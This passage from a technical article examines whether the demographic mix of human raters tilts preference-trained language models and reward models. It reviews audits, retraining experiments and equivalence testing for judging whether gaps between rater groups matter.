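| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The panel's model beat it 61.8% of the time (60.2% to 63.4%). Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing representativeness brings a model closer to the public's values.

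### Why representativeness is unlikely to explain the panel's lead

The researchers' own mathematics casts doubt on that explanation for the larger figure. Let L_i be the average training loss on rater i's choices, π_i that rater's chance of selection, and k the panel size. They prove that

average loss over all possible panels = (1/k) × Σ π_i L_i

The right-hand side is the loss used to train the weighted model, so weighting and drawing a panel target the same demographic mix. If that mix explained the panel's success, weighting should work about as well, but its gain on the log-odds scale is only a sixth as large (0.08 against 0.48). The proof covers only training losses, so models trained on single panels could still be better on average than the weighted model. That advantage would come from training on a small panel rather than from the panel's demographics.

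Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in PRISM's US group, while 27 were in the UK group and most of the rest were from elsewhere. If the test favored American values, the model trained on the US sample should have had the advantage, but the panel's model beat it 57.6% of the time.

Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery's fairness explains this result. The lottery gives people with rare combinations of traits a reasonable chance of selection, and gives people with identical traits the same chance. But the researchers drew only one panel, and even a fair lottery can select 145 unusual people.

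Repetition is another possible explanation. All the models trained for 3,538 steps, enough for two passes through the full data. The panel supplied a tenth as many pairs, so its model trained on each one about 20 times. The ranking in the table follows the number of passes, apart from the small gap between the two models trained on all raters. Repeated passes make a model fit its training pairs more closely, and since these models started without any chat training, that alone might have produced better answers.

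The models trained on the panel and the US sample had moved further from their starting point than the others, so Sana and colleagues retrained them with fewer steps to match the others' distance. The ranking stayed the same, and the panel's score fell only from 2.46 to 2.44. But the panel's model still made about 12 passes through its data and the US sample's about seven, so we can't infer from this check what would happen with two passes.

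With about 12 passes each, the panel's model scored 2.44 and the US sample's model scored 2.12, although these scores come from slightly different contests. This is some evidence that repetition doesn't fully explain the gap. The training method may have contributed, because Sana and colleagues gave every panel member equal weight but don't describe doing so for the US sample. Chance may also have raised the panel's score.

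The chance selection of individual raters could easily matter more than their demographic mix. If individuals vary as much as in the earlier examples, chance would typically shift the average of 145 people by 1.3 percentage points. If the groups differ by 4 points, changing one group's share by 20 percentage points would shift the average by only 0.8 points.

Sana and colleagues don't report a necessary control: a model trained in the same way on ratings from 145 people drawn at random, without quotas. Using several random panels and several with quotas would be better still, since the variation within each set would show how much the results depend on who was drawn. If models trained on the random panels' ratings also won about 60% of the time, the quotas would have contributed little.

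### What the 52% win rate measures

The comparison between the weighted and unweighted models is fairer, because both were trained on data from all the raters, with two passes through it. But weighting adjusted for demographics and also made each rater's total weight independent of how many pairs they had supplied. In the unweighted data, raters with more pairs counted for more. Some of the 2-point advantage may come from the second change. Training a model with equal weight for every rater and no demographic adjustment would separate the two effects.

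The interval of 50.6% to 53.4% comes from resampling the test questions, so it doesn't cover chance differences between training runs or the choice of raters. The weighted model also came out ahead with two smaller Llama models, and its lead in average score grew from 0.04 with 1 billion parameters to 0.08 with 8 billion. The lead is therefore less likely to be an accident of one training run, but all three sizes were trained on the same people's ratings, weighted the same way.

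GPT-5.2's bias toward longer answers is unlikely to explain the win rates. As the judge, it chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. At that rate, length alone could produce a 52.0% win rate only if the weighted model gave the longer answer about 77% of the time, and it could not produce a 61.8% win rate. The judge's rankings were also fairly consistent when the same answers were presented in a different order. But no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether Americans would rank the answers the same way.

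Two models can also behave differently and still have a win rate near 50%. If one model gave religious condolences and the other secular ones, a judge who liked both equally would pick each about half the time. Principles with broad support leave little room for groups to disagree, so this test may miss the behaviour that a change in the mix of raters affects most. Counting how often each model gives a particular kind of answer would measure the tilt more directly.

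### National opinions from neutral conversations

A more speculative concern is that raters' choices about everyday topics could affect a model's opinions on other subjects. One small, informal experiment tested this with PRISM participants from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations in which they had not been asked to discuss values or controversial topics. For each country, the experimenters used DPO to train a copy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 600 pairs of high- and low-scored answers.

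They then gave the four models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and compared the probabilities each model gave the options with the answers of people in each country. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, all four models scored about 0.74 for the US and the UK, and 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. No model matched the country its ratings came from significantly better than it matched the other three.

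Every model was closer to American and British opinion, whichever country's ratings it was trained on. Comparing a model's closeness to its own country's opinions with its closeness to other countries' is therefore not a good test of transfer. On that comparison, the American and British models seem to have an advantage at home (about +0.02 each), while the Chilean and Mexican models seem to have a disadvantage (−0.03 and −0.02). Comparing different models on the same country's opinions is more informative. The British model was closer to Chilean opinion than the Chilean model was, by a small but statistically significant 0.0024 (p < 0.001).

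The American and British models differed slightly in style. Across 290 texts on neutral prompts, 3 of 22 features differed reliably, where chance would produce about one. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks, with effect sizes of 0.17 to 0.27 standard deviations. A classifier using all 22 features identified the model correctly 52.7% of the time, give or take 9.6 points, which is indistinguishable from guessing. With only one model per country, even the reliable differences may come from the individual training runs rather than the raters' nationality.

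Small national differences in everyday preferences could explain the null result on opinions. In Ali and colleagues' survey, German and American raters did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, and the largest gap was 0.15 in log-odds. But a tiny model trained on 600 pairs could also fail to show a real effect, and its opinions probably came mostly from the text it was trained on before preference training.

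The answers in the training pairs may have been another obstacle. PRISM's participants chose between ordinary chatbots' replies, which Zhang and colleagues consider too alike to teach a model how people's preferences differ. In their tests, models learned those differences much better from deliberately contrasting answers.

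## What audits of reward models can and cannot say about raters

Few researchers have the data to retrain a model on each group's ratings, but anyone can download a public reward model and use it to score chosen texts. Such an audit can show that the model scores one group's views higher, but not that this group supplied most of the ratings. The scores also depend on the language model the developer started from, the answers the raters compared and the wording of the test prompts.

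### A left lean without political raters

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. The MIT News article *Study* gives "The government should heavily subsidize health care" as an example of a left-leaning statement.

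Three public reward models trained on human preferences all scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, but the gap depended on the topic. In a regression across the three models, left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 higher on climate change, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 higher on taxation. These gaps are in raw reward units, which differ from model to model, so they don't convert into a share of choices.

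Left-leaning raters are not the only possible explanation for this result. Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models on data where the better answer was simply the true one, such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. At most about 2% of the examples in any dataset had political content, and the researchers removed what they found. They used three sizes of the Pythia language model and four datasets, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

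Raters' political tastes seem unlikely to have entered through data like these. Fulay and colleagues checked whether a simple model of word sequences would show the same lean, which would point to differences in style between true and false statements. The simple model showed the lean clearly only for a dataset of facts that language models had written. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. GPT-3.5 may also have written better statements for one side, which would affect any reward model. Raters may still have contributed to the lean of the three public models, but the lean alone is not evidence that they did.

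### Comparing rewards with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with demographic groups directly. One source of data was a set of 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 groups defined by 12 traits. The measure of alignment takes four steps:

1. Give the reward model a survey question with each possible answer in turn, and record the rewards.
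2. Turn the rewards into shares that add up to 1, by dividing e^reward for each answer by the sum over all answers.
3. Measure the distance between these shares and the shares of the group's members who chose each answer.
4. Divide by the largest possible distance, subtract the result from 1, and average over all questions.

A score of 1 means the shares are identical. For the Pew questions, whose answers have a natural order, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one set of shares has to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. On a yes-or-no question, this is the gap in percentage points, so if the reward model's shares are 50/50 and the group's are 60/40, the alignment is 0.9.

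The seven reward models ranked the 60 groups in a similar order. A Friedman test, which checks whether several rankings agree more than chance would make them, gave a statistic of 295.7 (p < 0.001). The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67. These figures are really one result in two forms. With m reward models and k groups,

W = Friedman statistic / (m(k − 1)) = 295.7 / (7 × 59) = 0.716

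average rank correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1) = 0.67

where W is Kendall's measure of agreement between rankings. Neither figure depends on how far apart the groups are. If every reward model matched one group 0.001 better than the next, both would be as high as if the steps were 0.01.

Elle plots the groups' alignment scores but doesn't give the numbers, so the gaps between them have to be estimated another way. The gaps have an upper limit, because two groups' alignment with the same reward model can't differ by more than the distance between the groups' own answers. If two groups differ by 4 percentage points on yes-or-no questions, their alignment scores differ by at most 0.04.

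Reward models differ from each other by much more than that. On PRISM, where Elle used a different distance (Jensen–Shannon) because the options have no order, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for the worst model to 0.930 for the best. By that measure, if two groups differ by 4 points near an even split, a reward model's alignment with one can differ from its alignment with the other by at most about 0.03. Elle concludes that the absolute level of alignment depends mainly on the choice of reward model, and that only the order depends on the group.

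Some variation between reward models may have nothing to do with opinions. Suppose one reward model scores "yes" 0.4 above "no" and another scores it 4 above. Both rank the answers the same way, but their scores convert to shares of 60/40 for the first and 98/2 for the second. Against a group that splits 60/40, their alignment scores are 1.00 and 0.62. Elle treats the rankings as what matters for training, but the size of the margins also matters under a KL penalty.

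The reward models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best, which may also be because opinion within those groups is more evenly split. A reward model whose shares are 50/50 on every question would match a group that splits 60/40 better than one that splits 80/20. If people with less education disagree more among themselves than graduates do, any reward model with nearly even shares will tend to match them better, whoever its raters were. Ranking the groups by how evenly they split would show how much of the ordering this accounts for.

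Agreement between the reward models was strongest on income (a correlation of 0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and weak on ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). For traits with only two groups, these correlations are weak evidence, because any two reward models either agree completely or disagree completely. The 0.43 for sex means that six of the seven models matched the same sex better, and seven fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. The reward models also aren't independent, since three come from the same project, OpenAssistant.

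### Agreement with people's own choices

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used PRISM participants' scores for chatbot answers, which are closer than survey answers to what raters judge. They turned these scores into pairs of answers and counted how often a reward model preferred the same answer as the participant. For each combination of nine traits and nine reward models, they report the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. The averages and counts below come from these 81 results.

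| Trait | Average gap (points) | Range across reward models | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment status | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 |
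| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |

Larger gaps between groups are not always more likely to be statistically significant. The gaps for English proficiency are about twice those for age but reach significance half as often. For one reward model built on Qwen 2.5, a 10.1-point gap between religions is not significant (p = 0.22), while a 1.0-point gap between genders is (p = 0.047).

The likely reason is that the largest gaps involve very small groups. The difference between the highest and lowest group also exaggerates the true gap, and more so when there are more groups. If ten groups all had the same true agreement and each estimate had a standard error of 2 points, chance alone would put about 6 points between the highest and the lowest. With three groups it would be about 3.5. The paper's list of religions has ten entries, including Sikhism and folk religion, so the 11.6 points for religion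 and the 2.5 for gender aren't comparable. The p-values are also probably too low, because the chi-squared test treats each pair as independent even though one participant's four answers to a single prompt make six pairs.

Two groups with identical preferences can still differ in how often they agree with a reward model if one group answers at random more often. In the earlier example, a reward model that always picks the warmer answer would agree with the more consistent group 68% of the time and with the other 64%. The same could easily happen with groups that differ in English proficiency, if people with basic English find it harder to compare two long answers. Ties add to the problem because Li and colleagues' formula counts two equal scores as a preference for the second answer.

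Other biases can look like group favouritism. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues find in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still have problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. If one group likes long answers more than another does, a reward model that overrates length will agree with that group more often, even if nobody in that group rated its training data.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps for location, ethnicity and religion may come from the uneven distribution of labellers around the world. This is plausible, but their audit can't test it because, as they say in an appendix, real RLHF datasets don't record which group a label came from. The closest they come to a test is comparing two reward models with the same base model and different preference data. Averaged over the nine traits, the gap was 6.4 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 5.1 for Eurus-RM-7B.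 Such datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as in who or what labelled them, so the raters are only one possible cause of the 1.3-point difference.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions while posing as a member of each group, then compared the average rewards. Its answers as a non-binary person scored 0.55 lower than its answers as a woman. The gap between the non-religious and Buddhist personas was 0.90. If the scores are on the log-odds scale, the higher-scoring persona would win 63% and 71% of comparisons, respectively. But if GPT-4o imitates Buddhists badly, a low score is not evidence that the reward model, let alone its raters, disfavours Buddhists' views.

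### A repair and its price

Li and colleagues propose a fix called FaRM, which continues training the reward model on pairs of persona answers that it had scored differently. For answers a₁ and a₂ from different groups, it minimises

(1 − λ) × average of (r(a₁) − r(a₂))² + λ × (distance from the original parameters)²

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the KL penalty. The first term pushes the two rewards together. The second keeps the reward model from forgetting everything else, since giving every answer the same score would satisfy the first term perfectly.

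| Measure | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in agreement (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Chat accuracy | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Hard chat accuracy | 40.8% | 37.8% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| Safety accuracy | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning accuracy | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

Part of the improvement probably comes from the loss of accuracy. A reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. The Llama model's average accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. If random errors caused that fall and affected PRISM pairs equally, they would shrink the gap from 5.5 to about 4.3 points, accounting for half of the reported improvement. Li and colleagues also chose λ by looking at the test results, so the figures probably overstate the improvement slightly. But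 they also report that agreement rose for some groups that the reward models had matched poorly, which random errors wouldn't cause.

The repair also changes what the reward model is for. Making it score two opposing answers equally is reasonable if the difference between their scores was an accident, but if most people in every group prefer one of the answers, equal scores discard information that the developer paid for.

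### What the reward model inherits

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model keeps some leanings of the language model it was built from. They studied ten high-ranking public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. The possible answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into agency (success, skills, freedom) and communion (love, friends, relationships).

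When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten top-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

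Ten reward models from different developers are hard to compare because they differ in size and preference data. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained two of their own, one from a small Llama model and one from a small Gemma model, on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and shrank for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking before it closed.

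In a second dataset, increasing the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 narrowed the gap between the reward models, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000. That figure seems to depend on the pair of models, because a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two at the largest size. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves abilities of the original language model and may have preserved its leanings too.

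In the controlled runs, the same people (or AI judges) labelled the data for both reward models, so differences between raters can't explain why one model favours freedom and the other love. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words before instruction training. An auditor who had only the Llama version might have guessed that its raters were unusually individualistic.

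An effect of 0.4 standard deviations looks large beside the gaps of 0.11 to 0.20 between the rater groups that Ali and colleagues trained on. The comparison is loose because the effect concerns the ranking of single words, while the gaps concern people's scores for whole answers. Single words are also an odd test of a chatbot, though Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers. Christian and colleagues don't test whether inheritance explains the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, but it is an obvious possible explanation.

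### The same answer under a different prompt

An audit can also find a demographic effect that concerns the person in the prompt rather than the rater. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested for this with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. The researchers kept the pairs where this shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model answered each prompt 16 times, and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The researchers used only answers with no racial or gendered words, so the text was identical both times.

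| Change in the prompt | Average change in reward | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Female to male | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The same answer scored higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. Demir and colleagues divide this effect into two parts, one of which is a constant bonus of about 0.24 for any answer to a white or male prompt. This bonus has no effect on training, even though it looks like the more offensive part, because the algorithm only compares answers to the same prompt.

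The other part, which does affect training, is a bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, given to answers written for the prompt in question. The margin between an answer written for the male prompt and one written for the female prompt is 0.29 higher under the male prompt than under the female one (0.379 − 0.088). The corresponding figure for race is 0.18. If the scores are on the log-odds scale, both differences exceed the tilt of 0.12 from an 80/20 mix of raters in the running example.

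The effect grew when Demir and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against this reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the model's answers to the two versions of a prompt became more different. Their best remedy scores both sets of answers under the same prompt and penalises any difference between the average scores, which slowed the divergence but didn't prevent it.

Both scores come from one reward model trained on one set of raters' choices, so a change in raters can't explain the difference. Raters of every background might prefer answers tailored to the person asking. Conversely, a reward model trained only on women's choices might give an answer the same score whether or not the prompt mentions a woman.

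Elle also added a description of a person from a given group to the survey questions. This changed the alignment scores reliably (p < 0.001 for all three phrasings) but only slightly, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15. Most reward models matched the group better without the description.

### Changing only the raters

The leanings of a finished reward model have several sources, which a simple sum can represent:

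observed margin = base model + prompts and answers + raters + training settings

The real parts can interact, but the sum is enough to show the difficulty. An audit measures the left-hand side, and no number of additional test questions will divide it into the four terms on the right. Christian and colleagues isolated the first term by training two reward models that differed only in the base model. Isolating the third takes the same approach with the raters:

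1. Have people from both groups judge the same pairs of answers, under the same instructions.
2. Train one reward model on each group's choices, from the same base model and with the same settings.
3. Score a fresh set of pairs with both, and subtract one margin from the other.
4. Compare the result with the differences that shuffled group labels produce.

The groups' own choices on the fresh pairs show how much the two reward models should differ. If one group prefers the warmer answer 55% of the time and the other 45%, their log-odds differ by 0.40. If the reward models' margins differ by only 0.20, half of the group difference was lost in training. The base model could be responsible, because a reward model trained on few comparisons stays close to where it started. Running the experiment on two base models would show whether it is.

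Even this design can trace the tilt only to the people in a group, not to the trait that defines the group. Older raters may also be more religious or less used to chatbots, and the subtraction doesn't separate the effects of age, religion and familiarity with chatbots.

The main weakness of the experiments that have varied the raters is that the groups in Ali and colleagues' and Sana and colleagues' data mostly judged different answers. The Community Alignment dataset is better suited because it has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. If each prompt's raters split evenly between two groups, each group would supply about 12,900 judgements. That is as small as the smallest of Christian and colleagues' training runs, and many of the judgements would concern the same few answers, so the result might well underestimate the tilt.

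A developer who keeps rater IDs has far more data and could use it to test how much a rater group tilts the reward model, for instance by raising that group's share from 50% to 80% and retraining. Outsiders who have only the finished reward model can't do this, because they have no model trained on a different mix of raters to compare it with.

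## What a report on rater groups should state

Outsiders who can't retrain a model rely on what researchers and developers publish about their raters, which is often very little. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews human evaluation in computational linguistics papers and finds that 23% of them don't give the number of annotators and 15% don't give the sample size. Only 9% report statistical metrics, and none use a power analysis, which calculates how many judgements a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

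Studies that compare rater groups usually do report whether they detected a difference. There are reasonable arguments that this is enough.

### Why detection might be enough

Averaging does not remove a consistent difference between groups, however small, and strong optimisation can turn a 3-point lean among raters into a 27-point lean in the model. Calling such a gap small may therefore give false reassurance. On this view, any detected difference is reason enough to balance the raters.

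Developers can also use size thresholds to justify neglecting a minority. Suppose 1% of raters belong to a religious minority and choose the secular condolence 20% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 60% of the time. The gap is 40 points, but group membership explains only 0.7% of the variance in choices, and leaving the minority out would raise the pooled rate by 0.4 points. A developer who ignored any group difference that explains less than 1% of the variance would ignore this minority's preferences. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean failing to take a minority's preferences into account when ethics requires it.

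This is a good argument against a threshold based on variance, but the 40-point gap is also an effect size, and reporting it would have exposed the problem. Relying on detection can be worse for minorities, because detecting a difference takes many raters. If a study has 25 minority raters who make 20 judgements each, it has a 90% chance of detecting a gap only when the gap is at least about 12 points, even with 1,000 people in the comparison group. A developer who acts only on detected differences could avoid detecting most of them by recruiting few people from small groups.

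### What size adds to a decision

With 20,000 independent judgements per group, a study has a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 1.6 points. At that scale, most comparisons between groups will probably detect a difference, and the developer still has to decide what to spend money on.

Consider a developer with 50 raters, 40 from group A and 10 from group B, who wants the average preference of an even mix. One option is to replace 15 of group A's raters with people from group B. Another is to hire 150 more people in the same proportions. If individuals within each group differ with a standard deviation of 16 points, the typical error is

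√( (0.3 × gap)² + 16²/number of raters )

| Raters | Typical error, 4-point gap | Typical error, 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50, split 80/20 | 2.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 50, split 50/50 | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 200, split 80/20 | 1.6 points | 6.1 points |

If the gap between rater groups is 4 points, hiring more raters helps more than balancing the groups, but if the gap is 20 points, hiring more raters hardly helps. The developer can't tell from a p-value which case applies.

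### Psychology's dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for decades about when a small effect matters. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked psychologists at Yale how much of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit, on a single attempt, comes from differences in skill. The median of their 61 estimates was 25%. Batting averages, the share of attempts that produce a hit, have a mean of about 0.270 and a standard deviation of about 0.025 among major league players, so the answer is

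0.025² / (0.270 × 0.730) = 0.0032, or about 0.3%

Skill still matters because a player bats hundreds of times. Over 550 attempts, roughly a season, luck largely cancels out, and the same differences in skill explain about 64% of the variance in players' averages. Abelson concluded that a tiny share of variance can be important only if the effect accumulates. In a 1986 draft reply, the biostatistician James Hanley found this less of a paradox, because a single yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict whatever causes it. The same is true of a single choice between two answers. In the 52/48 example, group membership explains 0.16% of the variance, about half as much as batting skill explains in a single at-bat.

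Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, object to squaring correlations. In one example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime explains 80% of the variance in winnings and the nickel 20%, although a dime is worth only twice as much. Likewise, doubling a small gap between rater groups doubles the tilt but quadruples the share of variance. Funder and Ozer call a correlation of 0.05 "very small" for single events but potentially consequential over many. They add that some effects fade with repetition, and that a study needs about 1,500 people just to distinguish a correlation that small from zero.

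In 2022, Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Jason Rentfrow called small effects the indispensable foundation of a cumulative psychology, partly because they add up over time and across large populations. In a reply titled *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argued that anyone who claims an effect accumulates needs evidence, or at least reasoning that could be proved wrong. Their example is the Implicit Association Test, a measure of unconscious bias. Its defenders had argued that its small effects accumulate, but hadn't shown this or explained how it would happen.

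Primbs and colleagues also warn of the "crud factor", the tendency of almost all variables in a large psychological dataset to correlate slightly with each other. These correlations may reach 0.10 in some fields. For two groups of equal size whose combined choices split almost evenly, a correlation of 0.10 is a 10-point gap, as large as the 55% against 45% used to calculate the 0.12 tilt. A psychologist testing a theory may have good reason to dismiss such a correlation, but a developer has less reason to, because the reward model learns the gap whatever caused it. The cause still affects the remedy, since balancing raters by age won't reliably help if the real difference is in experience with chatbots.

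The two sides have since moved closer. Primbs and colleagues want researchers to judge an effect against its costs, against other effects or against the smallest effect that would matter. According to Pangea Lab's *“Hot Paper” Spotlight*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow proposed in 2024 that researchers report results in more detail and either set benchmarks for each context or drop them altogether.

### Does a rater difference accumulate?

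In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues looked at 48 papers that cite the 2022 article by Götz and his co-authors. Of these, 31 cited it to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered arguments against that importance. Anvari and colleagues ask researchers to name the mechanisms that would amplify an effect and those that would counteract it.

Collecting more labels averages out individual differences between raters and leaves the group difference, but doesn't enlarge it. Optimisation can enlarge it, and the formula for KL-penalised training gives the amount. With a 4-point gap between groups, moving from an even mix to 80/20 tilts the reward by 0.05 towards warm answers. If the starting model gives each of two otherwise equal answers half the time, training with a KL penalty coefficient of λ = 0.4 raises the share of warm answers to 53%. The effect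 could be smaller if the answers differ greatly in quality, the starting model already strongly prefers one answer, or rewards are clipped. Training a model on each mix, with random splits of the raters as the baseline, would show whether optimisation enlarges the difference.

Large numbers of users are a weaker argument for balancing rater groups. A 3-point change affects 30,000 answers in a million conversations, but scale multiplies every other fault in the model too, so it is no reason to spend money on rater balance before, say, factual accuracy.

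The effects of repeated use on one person are more speculative. Someone who gets slightly warmer answers for a year might come to depend on them, stop noticing them, or ask the chatbot to be brisker. The experiments that trained models on different groups' ratings didn't follow users over time, so they provide no evidence about these effects.

### When the size depends on the study

A more practical objection is that there is no single gap between rater groups to report. The gap is larger when the answers being compared contrast than when they are similar, and it also depends on the topics, the rating scale and how the raters were recruited.

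Instructions may matter too. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people rated harm after a procedure to elicit their lived experience, and 44 rated it without the procedure. People with relevant lived experience gave higher ratings than others did, by 0.20 points without the procedure and 0.08 points after it. Going by the reported p-values, the change in this gap has a standard error of about 0.3, so the change could easily be due to chance. But the procedure raised the average rating by 0.34 points (p = 0.029), more than either gap.

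These problems affect detection just as much, because the p-value comes from the same prompts, scale and raters. Omitting the size of a gap prevents readers from comparing the finding with the results of other studies, and doesn't make it more general.

Some of the dependence is easy to reduce. Using choices instead of scores removes level differences, and reporting each topic separately shows differences that an average hides. Primbs and colleagues borrow an analogy from the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, in which a bulletproof vest has a large effect on survival among people who get shot but a tiny one across a population in which hardly anyone does. Similarly, an average gap of 4 points could come from a 40-point gap on a tenth of prompts and no gap on the rest.

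Different readings of a word like "helpful" are harder to deal with. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tests of measurement invariance, which check whether a question works the same way in both groups. One such test looks at whether people from different groups with similar overall scores still answer a particular item differently.

### Showing that a gap is negligible

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements of how someone should act in everyday scenarios. It reports that raters' tendency to choose actions showing a given trait "remained consistent" across demographic groups. A non-significant difference alone can't support a claim like this.

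Equivalence tests can. The researcher first chooses a smallest effect of interest, Δ, below which a gap would make no practical difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, which runs two one-sided tests:

z₁ = (gap + Δ) / SE and z₂ = (gap − Δ) / SE

If z₁ is above 1.645 and z₂ is below −1.645, the researcher can reject gaps of Δ or more in either direction, with a 5% error rate. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and Δ. Combined with an ordinary significance test, it distinguishes several results that a p-value alone would confuse. Here Δ is 4 points:

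| Gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Not shown | Negligible |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Real but negligible |
| 6 | 1.4 | 3.7 to 8.3 | Yes | Real, may matter |
| 10 | 1.0 | 8.4 to 11.6 | Yes | Large enough to matter |
| 4 | 3.2 | −1.3 to 9.3 | Not shown | Inconclusive |

The fourth row passes what Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls a minimum-effect test. This test rejects every gap too small to matter, not just a gap of zero.

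Equivalence tests also address part of the worry about minorities. For the 25 people in the earlier example, the 90% interval extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, so with Δ at 4 points the developer couldn't declare the gap negligible even if the group's choices matched everyone else's exactly. An inconclusive result gives the developer a reason to recruit more people from that group.

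To have a 90% chance of ruling out a 4-point gap when the true gap is zero, a study needs about 3,400 independent judgements per group. If each person makes 20 judgements, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person, that is about 490 people per group. If the true gap is 2 points, the study needs about three times as many. For studies that fall short, Lee recommends reporting the result together with the smallest margin the study could have detected.

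Choosing Δ is the hard part. Where theory and costs give no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researchers have the resources to study. Under this rule, a developer who ran a smaller study would get a larger Δ, so larger gaps could pass as negligible. With 100 people per group making one choice each, Δ would be about 21 points, and an observed gap of 9 points would count as negligible.

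Working backwards from the model's behaviour is better:

smallest gap (log-odds) = λ × smallest change in behaviour (log-odds) ÷ change in rater share

A developer might care about a 3-point change in how often the model gives warm answers (0.12 in log-odds) and be considering a move from an 80/20 mix of raters to an even one. With λ = 0.4, the smallest gap of interest between the groups is then 0.16 in log-odds, or 4 points. With λ = 0.1, it is only 1 point. The developer should choose this threshold before seeing the results, and set a lower one for topics where a wrong answer could seriously harm members of a group.

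### What the raters are there to do

How much a gap matters also depends on why the developer asked people for their judgement. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

- **Extension.** Raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, said they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used agreement with their labels to select raters.
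- **Evidence.** Raters help the developer find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves in 2022, which Coyne places here.
- **Authority.** Raters decide on behalf of the public, as a kind of "mini-legislature". Their standing comes from random and representative selection, not from being right.

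Coyne recommends a role for each kind of task. The last column below shows which difference would then matter most.

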